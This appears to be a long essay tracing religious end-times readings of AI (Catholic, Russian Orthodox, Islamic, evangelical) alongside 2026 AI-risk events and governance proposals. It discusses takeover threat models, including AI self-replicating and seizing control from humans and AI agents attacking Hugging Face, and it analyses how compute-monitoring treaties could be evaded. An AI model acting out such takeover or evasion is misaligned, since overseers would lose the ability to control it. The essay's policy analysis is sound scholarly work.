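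In its passage on autonomous weapons, the note also reports that some AI researchers see an "existential risk" to whole regions or to humanity itself, and says that the danger deserves serious attention. It asks that people always remain responsible for what an AI system does. *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*, a commentary on the encyclical, adds that the note opposed lethal autonomous weapons and wanted regulatory decisions spread over several levels of society. Catholic teaching calls this last idea subsidiarity, the principle that a higher authority should take over only what a lower one cannot do. According to the commentary, the encyclical's main advance lies in its scope and authority, because it makes AI part of the church's social teaching rather than an extra topic.

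In *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, given at the launch, Leo XIV (2026) thanked "Mr Olah" for coming. Christopher Olah is a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that Scott Alexander's satirical lecture had identified as the Beast. The pope accepted Olah's invitation "to walk together, to listen and to speak". His willingness to talk to a company that builds the technology is hard to reconcile with the idea that he only wants to exploit people's dislike of it. Critics of the industry could answer that a company risks nothing by making such an invitation and improves its reputation.

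Leo inherited papal support for a world public authority, a position very far from Thiel's. John XXIII wrote in *Pacem in Terris* (1963), during the nuclear arms race, that worldwide problems need a public authority of worldwide reach. He wanted countries to set it up by consent, never by force, and he applied subsidiarity to it so that it would not replace governments in their own affairs. Benedict XVI repeated the call in *Caritas in Veritate* (2009), writing of an urgent need for "a true world political authority". In his peace message for January 2024, Francis asked for a binding international treaty on AI.

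Benedict's words are awkward for Thiel, who spent much of his July essay arguing that Benedict secretly believed he was living in the end times. Even if Benedict did fear the Antichrist, he did not think a world authority had to be the Antichrist's government. Thiel could reasonably reply that consent and subsidiarity describe how a good authority would start and behave, but not how to remove one that has gone bad. The popes trust these principles to restrain the authority, but Bostrom's analysis of a singleton suggests that nobody outside it would be left to enforce them.

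### Kirill and Russia's mission

Patriarch Kirill, head of the Russian Orthodox Church, linked digital technology with the Antichrist years before ChatGPT. In a state television interview for Orthodox Christmas in January 2019, he said the Antichrist would be a person who headed the worldwide web and controlled all humanity. He said phones already record where their owners go and what they want, and that whoever held this knowledge would have enormous power. He therefore opposed any single centre of control, which he said would hasten the apocalypse, but he did not object to the gadgets themselves.

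Kirill's argument about phones resembles Thiel's fear of a world with "no outside left". It was also convenient for the Russian government, which complained that America had too much control over the internet. In May 2019 President Vladimir Putin signed a law that lets Russian officials take over the routing of the country's internet traffic and cut it off from the rest of the world. A national network protects Russians from a foreign centre of control but puts them under a domestic one, and someone who took Kirill's argument seriously would have to worry about both.

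For a time Kirill discussed AI in milder terms. In June 2025 he told church leaders that the changes it brings must not undermine the basic values of human existence, according to Orthodoxia News Agency's *Ο Πατριάρχης Μόσχας για τις επιπτώσεις της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης στην πνευματική ζωή* (2025). In a speech at the Kremlin in January 2026, he worried that unchecked AI in schools would weaken pupils' natural intelligence, as Orthodoxia News Agency's *Μόσχας Κύριλλος* (2026) reports. But on 13 February he warned the Moscow clergy of an apocalyptic threat. He reasoned that machines have no moral sense, so a society that hands its work to them may lose its own sense of good and evil, according to Life.ru's *Патриарх Кирилл связал приближение Апокалипсиса с развитием ИИ*.

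Patriarch Kirill went further on 26 November 2026, at the World Russian People's Council in Moscow's Cathedral of Christ the Saviour. He said some people fear that an AI controlling everything that keeps humans alive, with an army of robots, might decide that people are a redundant link in the chain. He added that the fulfilment of the prophecies of the Apocalypse "seems closer than ever", as translated in TASS's *Fulfillment of Apocalypse prophecies seems near amid AI development*. He named no date and no Antichrist, and he attributed the scenario to others. Kommersant's *Патриарх Кирилл связал приближение апокалипсиса с развитием ИИ* reports that he cited the alarm of scientists who develop neural networks.

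The scenario Patriarch Kirill borrowed, in which a machine regards people as surplus, fits Revelation badly because such a machine would need neither worshippers nor a mark. His worry that some people already accept AI's advice as objective truth is closer to Revelation 13. Albeu's *Patriarch Kirill warns* reports that he compared AI to a modern oracle.

He argued that people surpass machines only in will and morality, and that only faith in God can preserve these in a culture of endless consumption. He said Russia has kept a religious view of the world, so Russians "bear responsibility before the whole world". According to Albeu, he said Russia could help set limits on the technology by combining science with tradition. In another address, published by his press service and carried by Orthodoxia News Agency, he praised Russia's supreme commander-in-chief, Putin, as a man in whom faith and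 knowledge are united.

In March 2024, with Kirill presiding, the Council had already called the invasion of Ukraine a holy war and said that Russia was carrying out the mission of the "Restrainer" (*katechon*) in Paul's letter by protecting the world from globalism and from a West that had fallen into Satanism. Thiel gives that role to the United States, so each man assigns the task of holding back the Antichrist to his own country and sees the other's as at least a possible danger. Thiel admits, however, that the United States could end up serving the Antichrist instead. Paul's two verses are too obscure to settle which country, if either, has the role.

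Faith may well make some people more careful with machines, but it is much less clear how a religious Russia would restrain AI built elsewhere, since no Russian company is among the leading developers. The church's practical proposals are ordinary. Kirill has asked the state to control neural networks strictly, and in October 2026, according to Kommersant, church officials suggested that church and state jointly regulate AI-generated content. Joint regulation would give a government that already censors the news another means of censorship.

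In 2001, when believers were refusing taxpayer numbers because they saw them as the mark of the Beast, the Russian church's theological commission concluded that accepting a number was neither a sin nor a denial of faith. A statement like that calms people because it makes clear what the mark would have to involve, which Kirill's sentence about the Apocalypse does not do.

### The Dajjal

Muslims also expect a deceiver before the last judgment, the Dajjal, whom Jesus will kill when he returns. The Dajjal does not appear in the Quran. The details come from hadith, reports of what Muhammad said and did. The longest accounts are in the ninth-century collection of Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj, one of the two that Sunnis consider most reliable. The Dajjal is blind in one eye. He claims to be God, makes rain fall and crops grow for those who accept him, and leaves those who refuse him in poverty. He stays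 for forty days, the first as long as a year.

Muslims began to interpret the Dajjal, the false messiah of Islamic tradition, as a technology or a civilisation well before computers. In the 1890s Mirza Ghulam Ahmad, the founder of the Ahmadiyya movement, which most other Muslims regard as outside Islam, identified the Dajjal with European missionaries and his donkey with the railway. The Turkish scholar Said Nursi thought that hadith about the whole world hearing of the Dajjal in one day might refer to radio. In *The Road to Mecca* (1954), Muhammad Asad, an Austro-Hungarian journalist and convert from Judaism, took the one-eyed Dajjal as an image of modern technical civilisation, which sees material progress but is blind to the spirit. More recently, the Trinidadian preacher Imran Hosein has interpreted the Dajjal's first three days as the successive dominance of Britain, America and Israel.

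Since 2023, makers of religious videos have applied such readings to AI. Some say AI is the Dajjal, and others say he will use it. As with the Beast, it is easy to match some details of the description, but the match gets worse when an interpreter has to account for all of them.

| In the hadith | Applied to AI | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One blind eye, with "unbeliever" written between the eyes | A camera or a screen | Every believer can read the word, even one who cannot read |
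| Rain and crops at his command | Automated farming | Those who reject him lose their harvest |
| He kills a young man and revives him | Chatbots that imitate the dead | The man himself stands up and denounces him |
| The first day is as long as a year | An age of technology | The listeners ask how to pray on that day, and Muhammad tells them to estimate the times |
| He cannot enter Mecca or Medina | No obvious match | AI is already in use in both cities, for example to manage crowds of pilgrims |

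The fourth row also counts against Hosein, because people who ask how many prayers to say in a day that lasts a year mean a literal day. Jurists have taken the answer just as literally, and use it to work out prayer times in the far north, where the sun may not set for weeks.

The main scholarly objection is that the Dajjal is a person. The thirteenth-century jurist al-Nawawi, in his standard commentary on Muslim's hadith collection, quotes an earlier judge, Qadi Iyad, who says that the hadith about the Dajjal prove he is a particular individual through whom God will test people. Iyad was answering earlier groups that had denied this, including the Kharijites and some Mu'tazilite theologians. Islam Q&A, the website founded by the Saudi-based scholar Muhammad Salih al-Munajjid, likewise describes the Dajjal as a man descended from Adam. For most Sunnis this rules out AI as the Dajjal, much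 as the phrase "the man of sin" rules out AI as the Antichrist for many evangelicals, but it leaves open whether the Dajjal might use AI. The objection does not apply to Asad's reading if that reading is only a comparison, which is probably its most useful form.

Muslim tradition also warns against naming candidates for the Dajjal, the false messiah. Some of Muhammad's companions suspected that Ibn Sayyad, a strange boy in Medina who claimed to receive revelations, was the Dajjal. When Umar, later the second caliph, asked permission to kill him, Muhammad refused. He said that if the boy was the Dajjal, Umar would not be able to overcome him, and if he was not, there was no good in killing him. The story is about the harm to the person accused, whereas Irenaeus worried that a wrong guess about the Antichrist would leave Christians unprepared.

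The American scholar David Cook, in *Contemporary Muslim Apocalyptic Literature* (2005), and the French historian Jean-Pierre Filiu, in *Apocalypse in Islam*, both found that popular Arab writers since the 1980s had borrowed heavily from Christian prophecy books, antisemitic conspiracy theories and tales of flying saucers. One Egyptian author placed the Dajjal in the Bermuda Triangle. Because of this borrowing, similarities between Muslim and evangelical readings of technology do not independently confirm either.

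The audience for such readings is nevertheless large. When the Pew Research Center asked Muslims in 23 countries whether they expected to live to see the Mahdi, the redeemer who in most accounts arrives shortly before the Dajjal, at least half said yes in nine countries. The survey dates from 2012 and earlier and did not cover AI. Prominent Muslim institutions have mostly treated AI as a question of ethics. In January 2023 the Mauritanian jurist Abdallah bin Bayyah and a representative of Israel's Chief Rabbinate signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a Vatican-sponsored declaration that Benanti had helped to write.

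### Chen Qiufan's comparison

The Chinese novelist Chen Qiufan doubts that people everywhere think about AI in religious terms. He wrote in *New Scientist* in October 2026 that Americans ask who will save or condemn them, while Chinese people ask whether they will miss an industrial revolution. This is one writer's observation about more than 1.7 billion people, though Chen has worked for Google and Baidu and wrote the story collection *AI 2041* (2021) with the investor Kai-Fu Lee.

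In one Chinese view, shaped by the country's history, falling behind in AI is itself the disaster to fear. Chinese schoolchildren learn that their country fell behind while Europe industrialised, and that foreign powers then invaded it, from the Opium War of 1839 onwards. Xi Jinping applied this history to computing in a 2016 speech on internet policy, when he said that China had lost its chance to advance with the world during the industrial revolution and had ended up taking beatings from others.

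In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83% of respondents in China and 39% in the United States said that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. Ipsos cautions that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and online than the population. The poll also doesn't measure religious views of AI, since a person can think AI harmful without thinking about salvation. Decades of fast economic growth could have made Chinese respondents more hopeful, and religion may explain some of the gap. Only about one Chinese adult in ten claims a religion in surveys, and about one in fifty is a Christian, so few people there learned the Book of Revelation as children.

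Chen's comparison is weaker on the American side. Many Americans think they are living in the end times, but participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments worried more about AI's present harms than about extinction. American politicians and investors, including Thiel, also often talk about losing the AI race to China, which is a version of the question Chen identifies as Chinese.

Chinese experts do discuss the risk of catastrophe. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In September 2024 a Chinese national standards committee warned in a safety framework that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. The framework mentions no demon, Beast or promised paradise. This is some evidence for Chen's view that the religious vocabulary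 is local, and strong evidence against critics who think the fear of losing control is only Christian eschatology in disguise.

East Asia has also had apocalyptic movements. Hong Xiuquan, who believed he was the younger brother of Jesus, led the Taiping rebellion of 1850 to 1864, in which at least twenty million people probably died. In Japan, the sect Aum Shinrikyo mixed Buddhist ideas with Revelation's Armageddon and released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995. South Korea, where roughly one person in five is Protestant, had its own panic over an implantable American microchip, and Protestant churches had to tell their members that it was not the mark of the Beast. The imagery in all these cases came at least partly from the Bible, so the contrast Chen noticed may depend more on where Christianity has spread than on any division between East and West.

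Leaders of Buddhist, Shinto and other Asian religions joined the Rome Call at a ceremony in Hiroshima in July 2024. The setting recalled the atomic bomb, but the text they signed calls for transparent and accountable machines and doesn't mention the end of the world. Some temples have gone further and used related technology. Since 2019 Kodaiji, a Zen temple in Kyoto, has had an android called Mindar preach on the Heart Sutra in the form of Kannon, the Buddhist figure of compassion. Revelation 13 also describes a speaking image, one that people are made to worship, but Mindar's priests regard it as a way to interest the young. The psychologist Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues reported in 2023 that temple visitors who had watched the android found it less credible than a human preacher and gave less money.

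## End-times belief and AI policy since the summer of 2026

Religious and secular warnings about AI mostly reached separate audiences until the late summer of 2026. Over the next twelve weeks, the American vice-president talked about AI and the Antichrist in the same interview, a researcher's post saying that AI could kill everyone drew more than 100 million views, and the head of Meta's AI laboratory wrote that people might lose control of the technology.

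### Vance, Coxon and the pulpits

Vice-President JD Vance is a Catholic convert whose political career Peter Thiel helped to finance. On 31 August the Christian podcaster Bryce Crawford published an interview in which he asked Vance about the end times. Vance said he did not know whether they had begun, but that he would be "not shocked if the Antichrist was walking among us". According to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026), he then said he felt a dark spiritual energy around some AI companies. He mentioned a burial ceremony for a retired AI model, perhaps the funeral fans held for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in 2025. He also called it "kind of satanic" to ask AI for marital advice.

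Both complaints are about people who treat machines as persons or confidants. Neither is about losing control of AI, and neither gives a government much reason to regulate AI developers. Vance's religious unease is therefore compatible with his arguments against "excessive regulation" of AI. His one firm demand for a limit concerns war. Earlier in the year, he told Air Force Academy graduates that people, not machines, must make life-and-death decisions.

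Vance caused more alarm when he said he was trying to do as much of God's work as possible, "and if that leads to the end times, OK". He added that it would also be great if his work led to a better world that lasted long after him. The United States had been at war with Iran for six months, and critics quoted in Common Dreams' *JD Vance Says If His Work With Trump 'Leads to the End* (2026) wondered whether he was at ease with nuclear war. Their worry was understandable, but just before the remark, he had explained that Catholics must improve the world because they don't know when God is coming, which is a reason not to plan policy around the end.

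Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a language model. In a thread on X, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said executives sound calmer in public than in private. In his view, Anthropic understands the danger but races anyway, because it trusts nobody else to be responsible.

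Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on giving AI the right goals, replied that Coxon was correct. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10% and admitted that the company has no plan yet for controlling the goals of a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another senior Anthropic researcher, also supported the thread, according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026).

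Researchers had quit over safety before, and in July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the American government to support ways of pacing AI development. Fortune (2026) counts at least five such resignations or mass statements since 2023. Coxon's resignation was harder to dismiss as marketing because, as he told Axios in *Scoop* (2026), he left before any of his shares in the company vested. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had worked there for four months and needed six for shares to vest.

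Many people took Coxon to be claiming more than he did. He gave no probability, and Hubinger's 10% covers the years to 2036, not 2030. Coxon told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, and he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He feared the effect of further racing and suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable. He also told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, a claim that can be checked much sooner than one about extinction.

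A week later, Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* asked British Christian scientists and ministers about the warnings. Gavin Merrifield, general secretary of Christians in Science, was cynical about companies that called for caution just as their share prices looked shaky. That suspicion fits executives better than Coxon. John Wyatt, a research scientist, thought extinction "overblown" but expected AI agents to become capable of catastrophic damage to computer systems. David Watts, a biophysicist, called the inevitability of superintelligence a myth that comes from materialism, and said that robots need electricity while humanity lived for millennia without it. But the world had fewer than two billion people when power stations were new, and the more than eight billion alive now could not switch electricity off because they depend on it for water, food and medicine.

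David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist and minister, and Mike Jackson, a Baptist minister, compared AI with the Tower of Babel, as Pope Leo had. The comparison lets a preacher urge caution without claiming that the end is near, because the Babel story is about an ambition people keep repeating.

American preachers made more use of Revelation. In a *Wall Street Journal* report of 11 October, Tim Higgins described a sermon by Joseph Hutchinson, 74, the South Carolina pastor who thinks secular warnings of doom vindicate preachers. Hutchinson started from Revelation and warned his congregation that "AI wants to be God". He told Higgins that in about fifty years of preaching he had never known people so anxious about anything, including wars and the economy. He gave the sermon because of his congregation's questions, which suggests that they had picked up the fear from the news before he connected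 it with prophecy.

Higgins thinks churches could become a political problem for OpenAI and Anthropic because many Americans already dislike data centres and roadside cameras, and churches are good at organising people. But one small congregation is weak evidence of a national movement.

### "Superintelligence is Arriving"

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published the essay "Superintelligence is Arriving" on X on 22 November. Two days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Independent mathematicians consider the proof almost certainly valid, according to a *Scientific American* report cited in The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*.

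Wang claims that no intellectual achievement compares with this proof. He grew up in Los Alamos, where the first atomic bomb was built, and thinks many physicists would call the bomb "a homework problem" by comparison, according to Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...': Meta AI chief says atomic bomb discovery is 'homework problem'*. He argues that AI research is much less demanding than the proof, so models will be able to automate it and improve themselves. He finds it hard to imagine people controlling that process if nothing constrains it, or controlling a system a thousand times smarter than they are. He concludes that the industry must leave its "default path" and refuse to hand society over to AI.

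The argument is weakest where it moves from mathematics to AI research. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so it can test thousands of a model's attempts and identify any that work. AI research and medicine need experiments that take time and often give ambiguous results. Wang accepts that experience and experimentation are still obstacles, so the dispute is over how quickly AI can overcome them.

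Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* points out that Wang also works for a company that is behind. A slowdown would hurt Meta less than it would hurt the leaders. In a second post, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he noted that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had asked all laboratories to use most of their computing power to serve customers instead of letting AI improve itself. That rule would suit a company with billions of users, but it could also reduce the danger.

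The Substack newsletter deadhidden published a prophetic reading the next day. It compared the builders with those of Babel, and said people need not believe that today's software is the final beast to recognise "the rehearsal" in a machine that speaks with confidence. It emphasised Wang's remark that an "alien mind" had helped with the proof. Wang meant that people do not understand how the model thinks, but the newsletter quoted a verse about testing spirits. The word "rehearsal" makes the reading impossible to disprove, because it fits whether the final beast comes next year or never. The post ends with an advertisement for a 175-page Bible-reading manual, so Andreessen's theory about bootleggers applies to prophecy as well.

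Wang and the newsletter both express the fear that people will not be able to govern what they build. Wang draws a conclusion about how companies should act, while the newsletter tells households to put the Bible above the screen and makes no recommendations to governments.

### Who decides, who enforces and who can leave

Thiel and some prophecy teachers fear that regulating AI will lead to a world state. The table compares the Beast's rule with the main proposals and with the outcomes in which one company or state wins the AI race.

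| | Who decides | Who enforces | Who can leave | What they monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Beast in Revelation 13 | One ruler | The beast from the earth, by death and exclusion from trade | Nobody | Worship |
| Call to pace the frontier | AI companies, later governments | Nobody yet | Any company | Models and safety work |
| White House accord | Each company | Its own board | Any signatory | Models and safeguards |
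| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Nobody | Either government | AI incidents |
| EU AI Act | The EU's member states and parliament | Regulators and courts, mainly by fines | A member state, or a company that gives up the market | AI products and models |
| Draft treaty to halt superintelligence | Member states, led by America and China | Members, by force in the last resort | A member, but the others could still act against it | Chips, large training runs and some research |
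| One company far ahead | Its executives or main shareholder | The company, while its government allows it | Customers, while rivals exist | Whatever users tell it |
| One state far ahead | Its government | Police and army | Other countries, until it can defeat them | Potentially everyone |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He feared that within a year the internet could be taken over by a swarm of AI agents that were more capable than those that attacked Hugging Face and no better behaved. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, companies to coordinate their pace, and governments to cooperate worldwide. Nothing in his proposals resembles Revelation 13. They would let a few executives influence the speed of a technology that affects everyone, but those executives already do that by competing.

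The White House accord of 29 September is also voluntary. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies should monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check their controls, hire an outside evaluator, and appoint a board committee to supervise all of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or single testing method.

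Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding". Courts enforce a constitution, but a company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord has none of the Beast's powers, and the signatories only leave open the possibility that its measures will become law.

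America and China announced their dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents a few days earlier. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the Americans write "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese write "AI". Trump uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, so the White House accord also covers systems far short of superintelligence. The two rivals cannot agree on a name for the subject, and they are a long way from forming a common government.

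Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this agreement. In the Chinese state news agency's account, carried in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said more generally that AI should stay under human control. If both governments kept to the rule Bessent described, they would be forbidding something close to the image of the beast in Revelation 13, a man-made object that has people killed.

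The EU AI Act has been enforceable against the makers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, test models and order a company to withdraw one from the European market. The Commission has this power over trade in Brussels, the same city as the imaginary Beast computer, but it can only exclude products from the market and leaves people free to buy and sell. The Act also bans some tools that a Beast would want, such as social scoring and harmful manipulation by AI, and restricts the police's use of live face recognition. But it does not cover military or national security uses, which a tyrant would probably turn to first.

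The strongest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft agreement to halt work on superintelligence until people can build it safely. Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what the research group Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4. They would keep any group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s in registered facilities open to monitoring. They would also ban some AI research. Members could use sanctions, sabotage and finally military strikes against countries that refused.

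Legislators have begun to make similar demands. Evangelicals Now reports that seventy British MPs and peers want their government to adopt a bill on superintelligence and work towards an international ban. After Wang's essay, the American congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

Like the Beast's rule in Revelation 13, MIRI's draft treaty aims to reach every nation and would allow force against those who resist. Its sanctions would also restrict trade, but for states rather than individuals. It lacks the single ruler, the worship, the speaking image and the mark. Members would register chips rather than people, and existing AI systems could stay in use. The treaty's members more closely resemble the ten kings of chapter 17, but the kings give the Beast their power, while members would give up only one kind of research.

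A more realistic worry is that monitoring would have to expand. One H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so sixteen would need about two years of continuous work to reach 10²⁴, which is why a smaller unregistered group seems tolerable. But Epoch AI has estimated that training methods became about three times as efficient each year. After two more years of this, sixteen chips could do equivalent training in under three months. To keep the original margin, members would have to lower the limit to about two chips, which small firms and some hobbyists own. The ban on research is meant to prevent this, but enforcing it would require checking what researchers are working on. If the ban failed, inspectors would have to accept the danger or adopt something closer to the surveillance Bostrom imagined.

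### One company or one state

Some prophecy teachers and some AI researchers share a fear of concentrated control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, lists a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a danger separate from a takeover by AI. Bryan Smith makes a similar point from scripture in Endtime Ministries' *The Race to Build a God?*, published in July 2026. He worries about centralised authority, which he finds at Babel and in the ten kings. He insists that the Bible never predicts AI and that AI is not itself a fulfilment of prophecy.

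Smith builds on Zuckerberg's complaint that some competitors talk about a single, tightly controlled AI as though they were "creating God". Zuckerberg wants many AI systems, controlled by many different people. He also controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he has the kind of authority within his own company that he warns about.

An AI company resembles the Beast's speaking image more literally than any regulator does, because hundreds of millions of people talk to its product. It can close their accounts, and a model with detailed information about each of them might persuade them. But the company has no police or army, it depends on others for chips and electricity, and its customers can switch to a rival. It would gain the Beast's other powers only if it could use its AI to defeat or control its own government.

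A state already has the police, the army and the power to freeze bank accounts. A government far ahead in AI could add a persuasive voice and surveillance that needs few human informers, and could demand public loyalty to its leader. It would lack authority over other nations until it could defeat them. In Revelation 13, people submit after asking who could fight the Beast. That question fits the winner of an arms race better than it fits a regulator, or a treaty body whose two strongest members distrust each other. Readers who take the chapter as a warning about power therefore have at least as much reason to fear an AI arms race as they do AI regulation or treaties.

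### Fatalism, opposition and alliance

Billet's surveys lent some support to the fear that belief in the end times makes people fatalistic, at least among those who believe the end is up to God. Joseph Mattera's article in The Christian Post, *AI will not have the final word over humanity* (2026), shows how a believer might reason. He writes that machines cannot exterminate humanity because history ends with Christ's victory, and that Jesus promised to cut the worst days short so that some would survive.

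This belief rules out human extinction but little else. Mattera accepts that people can cause enormous devastation, and one of his examples of God's authority is the Flood, which in Genesis left eight people alive. Someone who shares his belief could still expect AI to kill billions, and would then have nearly as strong a reason to prevent that as someone who expects everyone to die.

Religious opposition to global rules is easier to find than evidence of its influence. Lonsdale writes that in Christian thought the only throne over the whole earth is Christ's, and that for Jews the covenants with God hold that place. This is an argument against a world ruler, but someone who accepts it may distrust any worldwide authority, however narrow. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, and prophecy writers have warned against globalism for decades. But his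 stated reason is that rules would destroy the technology's potential, and competition with China would be enough to explain his policy. Fortune describes how Thiel has used columns, books and investments to weaken international institutions, so his theology may justify a policy he already preferred.

Religious voters could still block a treaty, because approval takes a two-thirds vote in the US Senate and 34 senators can stop it. In Pew's 2022 survey, 63% of evangelicals and 76% of members of historically Black Protestant churches believed in the end times. Pew's later survey of American religion puts the two groups at about 23% and 5% of adults, respectively. If belief is still as common among them, the believers in these groups make up about 18% of adults, or some 48 million people. They do not vote as a bloc, since most Black Protestants are Democrats and most white evangelicals are Republicans.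 Nobody seems to have polled either group on an AI treaty.

Some AI-risk advocates have seen the same numbers as an opportunity. In the Effective Altruism Forum's debate about the website that presented hostile AI as the Antichrist, one supporter estimated the world's evangelicals at 800 million to one billion and said the AI industry hardly notices them. (The World Evangelical Alliance claims to represent about 600 million.) Most Christians in the discussion opposed the plan. One thought it dishonest to steer people through religious beliefs that the campaigners did not share, and expected thoughtful Christians to notice. Another pointed out that many who study the end times expect a battle with a personal Satan, and that a killer AI would seem to them as impersonal as a meteor. The website's creator promised to consider dropping the approach.

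The plan could also have backfired. A Christian who became convinced that AI is the Antichrist's tool would probably want to stop it, but might also believe, based on the same prophecy, that the Antichrist will rule through a world government. That person would then see an international treaty against AI as part of the danger.

Mattera and Coxon would both deny a company the right to gamble with everyone's lives, but for different reasons. Mattera argues from God's ownership of creation, writing that no corporation or government has the moral authority to decide whether the human race continues. Coxon argues from the lack of public consent, and called the race to superintelligence a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from a private company's internal chat.

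Some religious leaders have already acted on AI for ethical reasons. In *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, Kim (2026), president of the National Association of Evangelicals, writes about the multifaith statement he signed at the Vatican in October 2025. Its five principles include accuracy and transparency. In May 2025 the evangelical pastors Samuel Rodriguez and Johnnie Moore urged Trump to develop useful AI tools but not autonomous machines that nobody could control.

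The broadest alliance formed that October, when the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Paolo Benanti, the friar who had advised the Vatican on AI, and the nationalist broadcaster Steve Bannon. The statement did not specify who would enforce the ban. MIRI proposes an international coalition with inspectors and, if necessary, bombs, but Bannon has spent years campaigning against far weaker international bodies.
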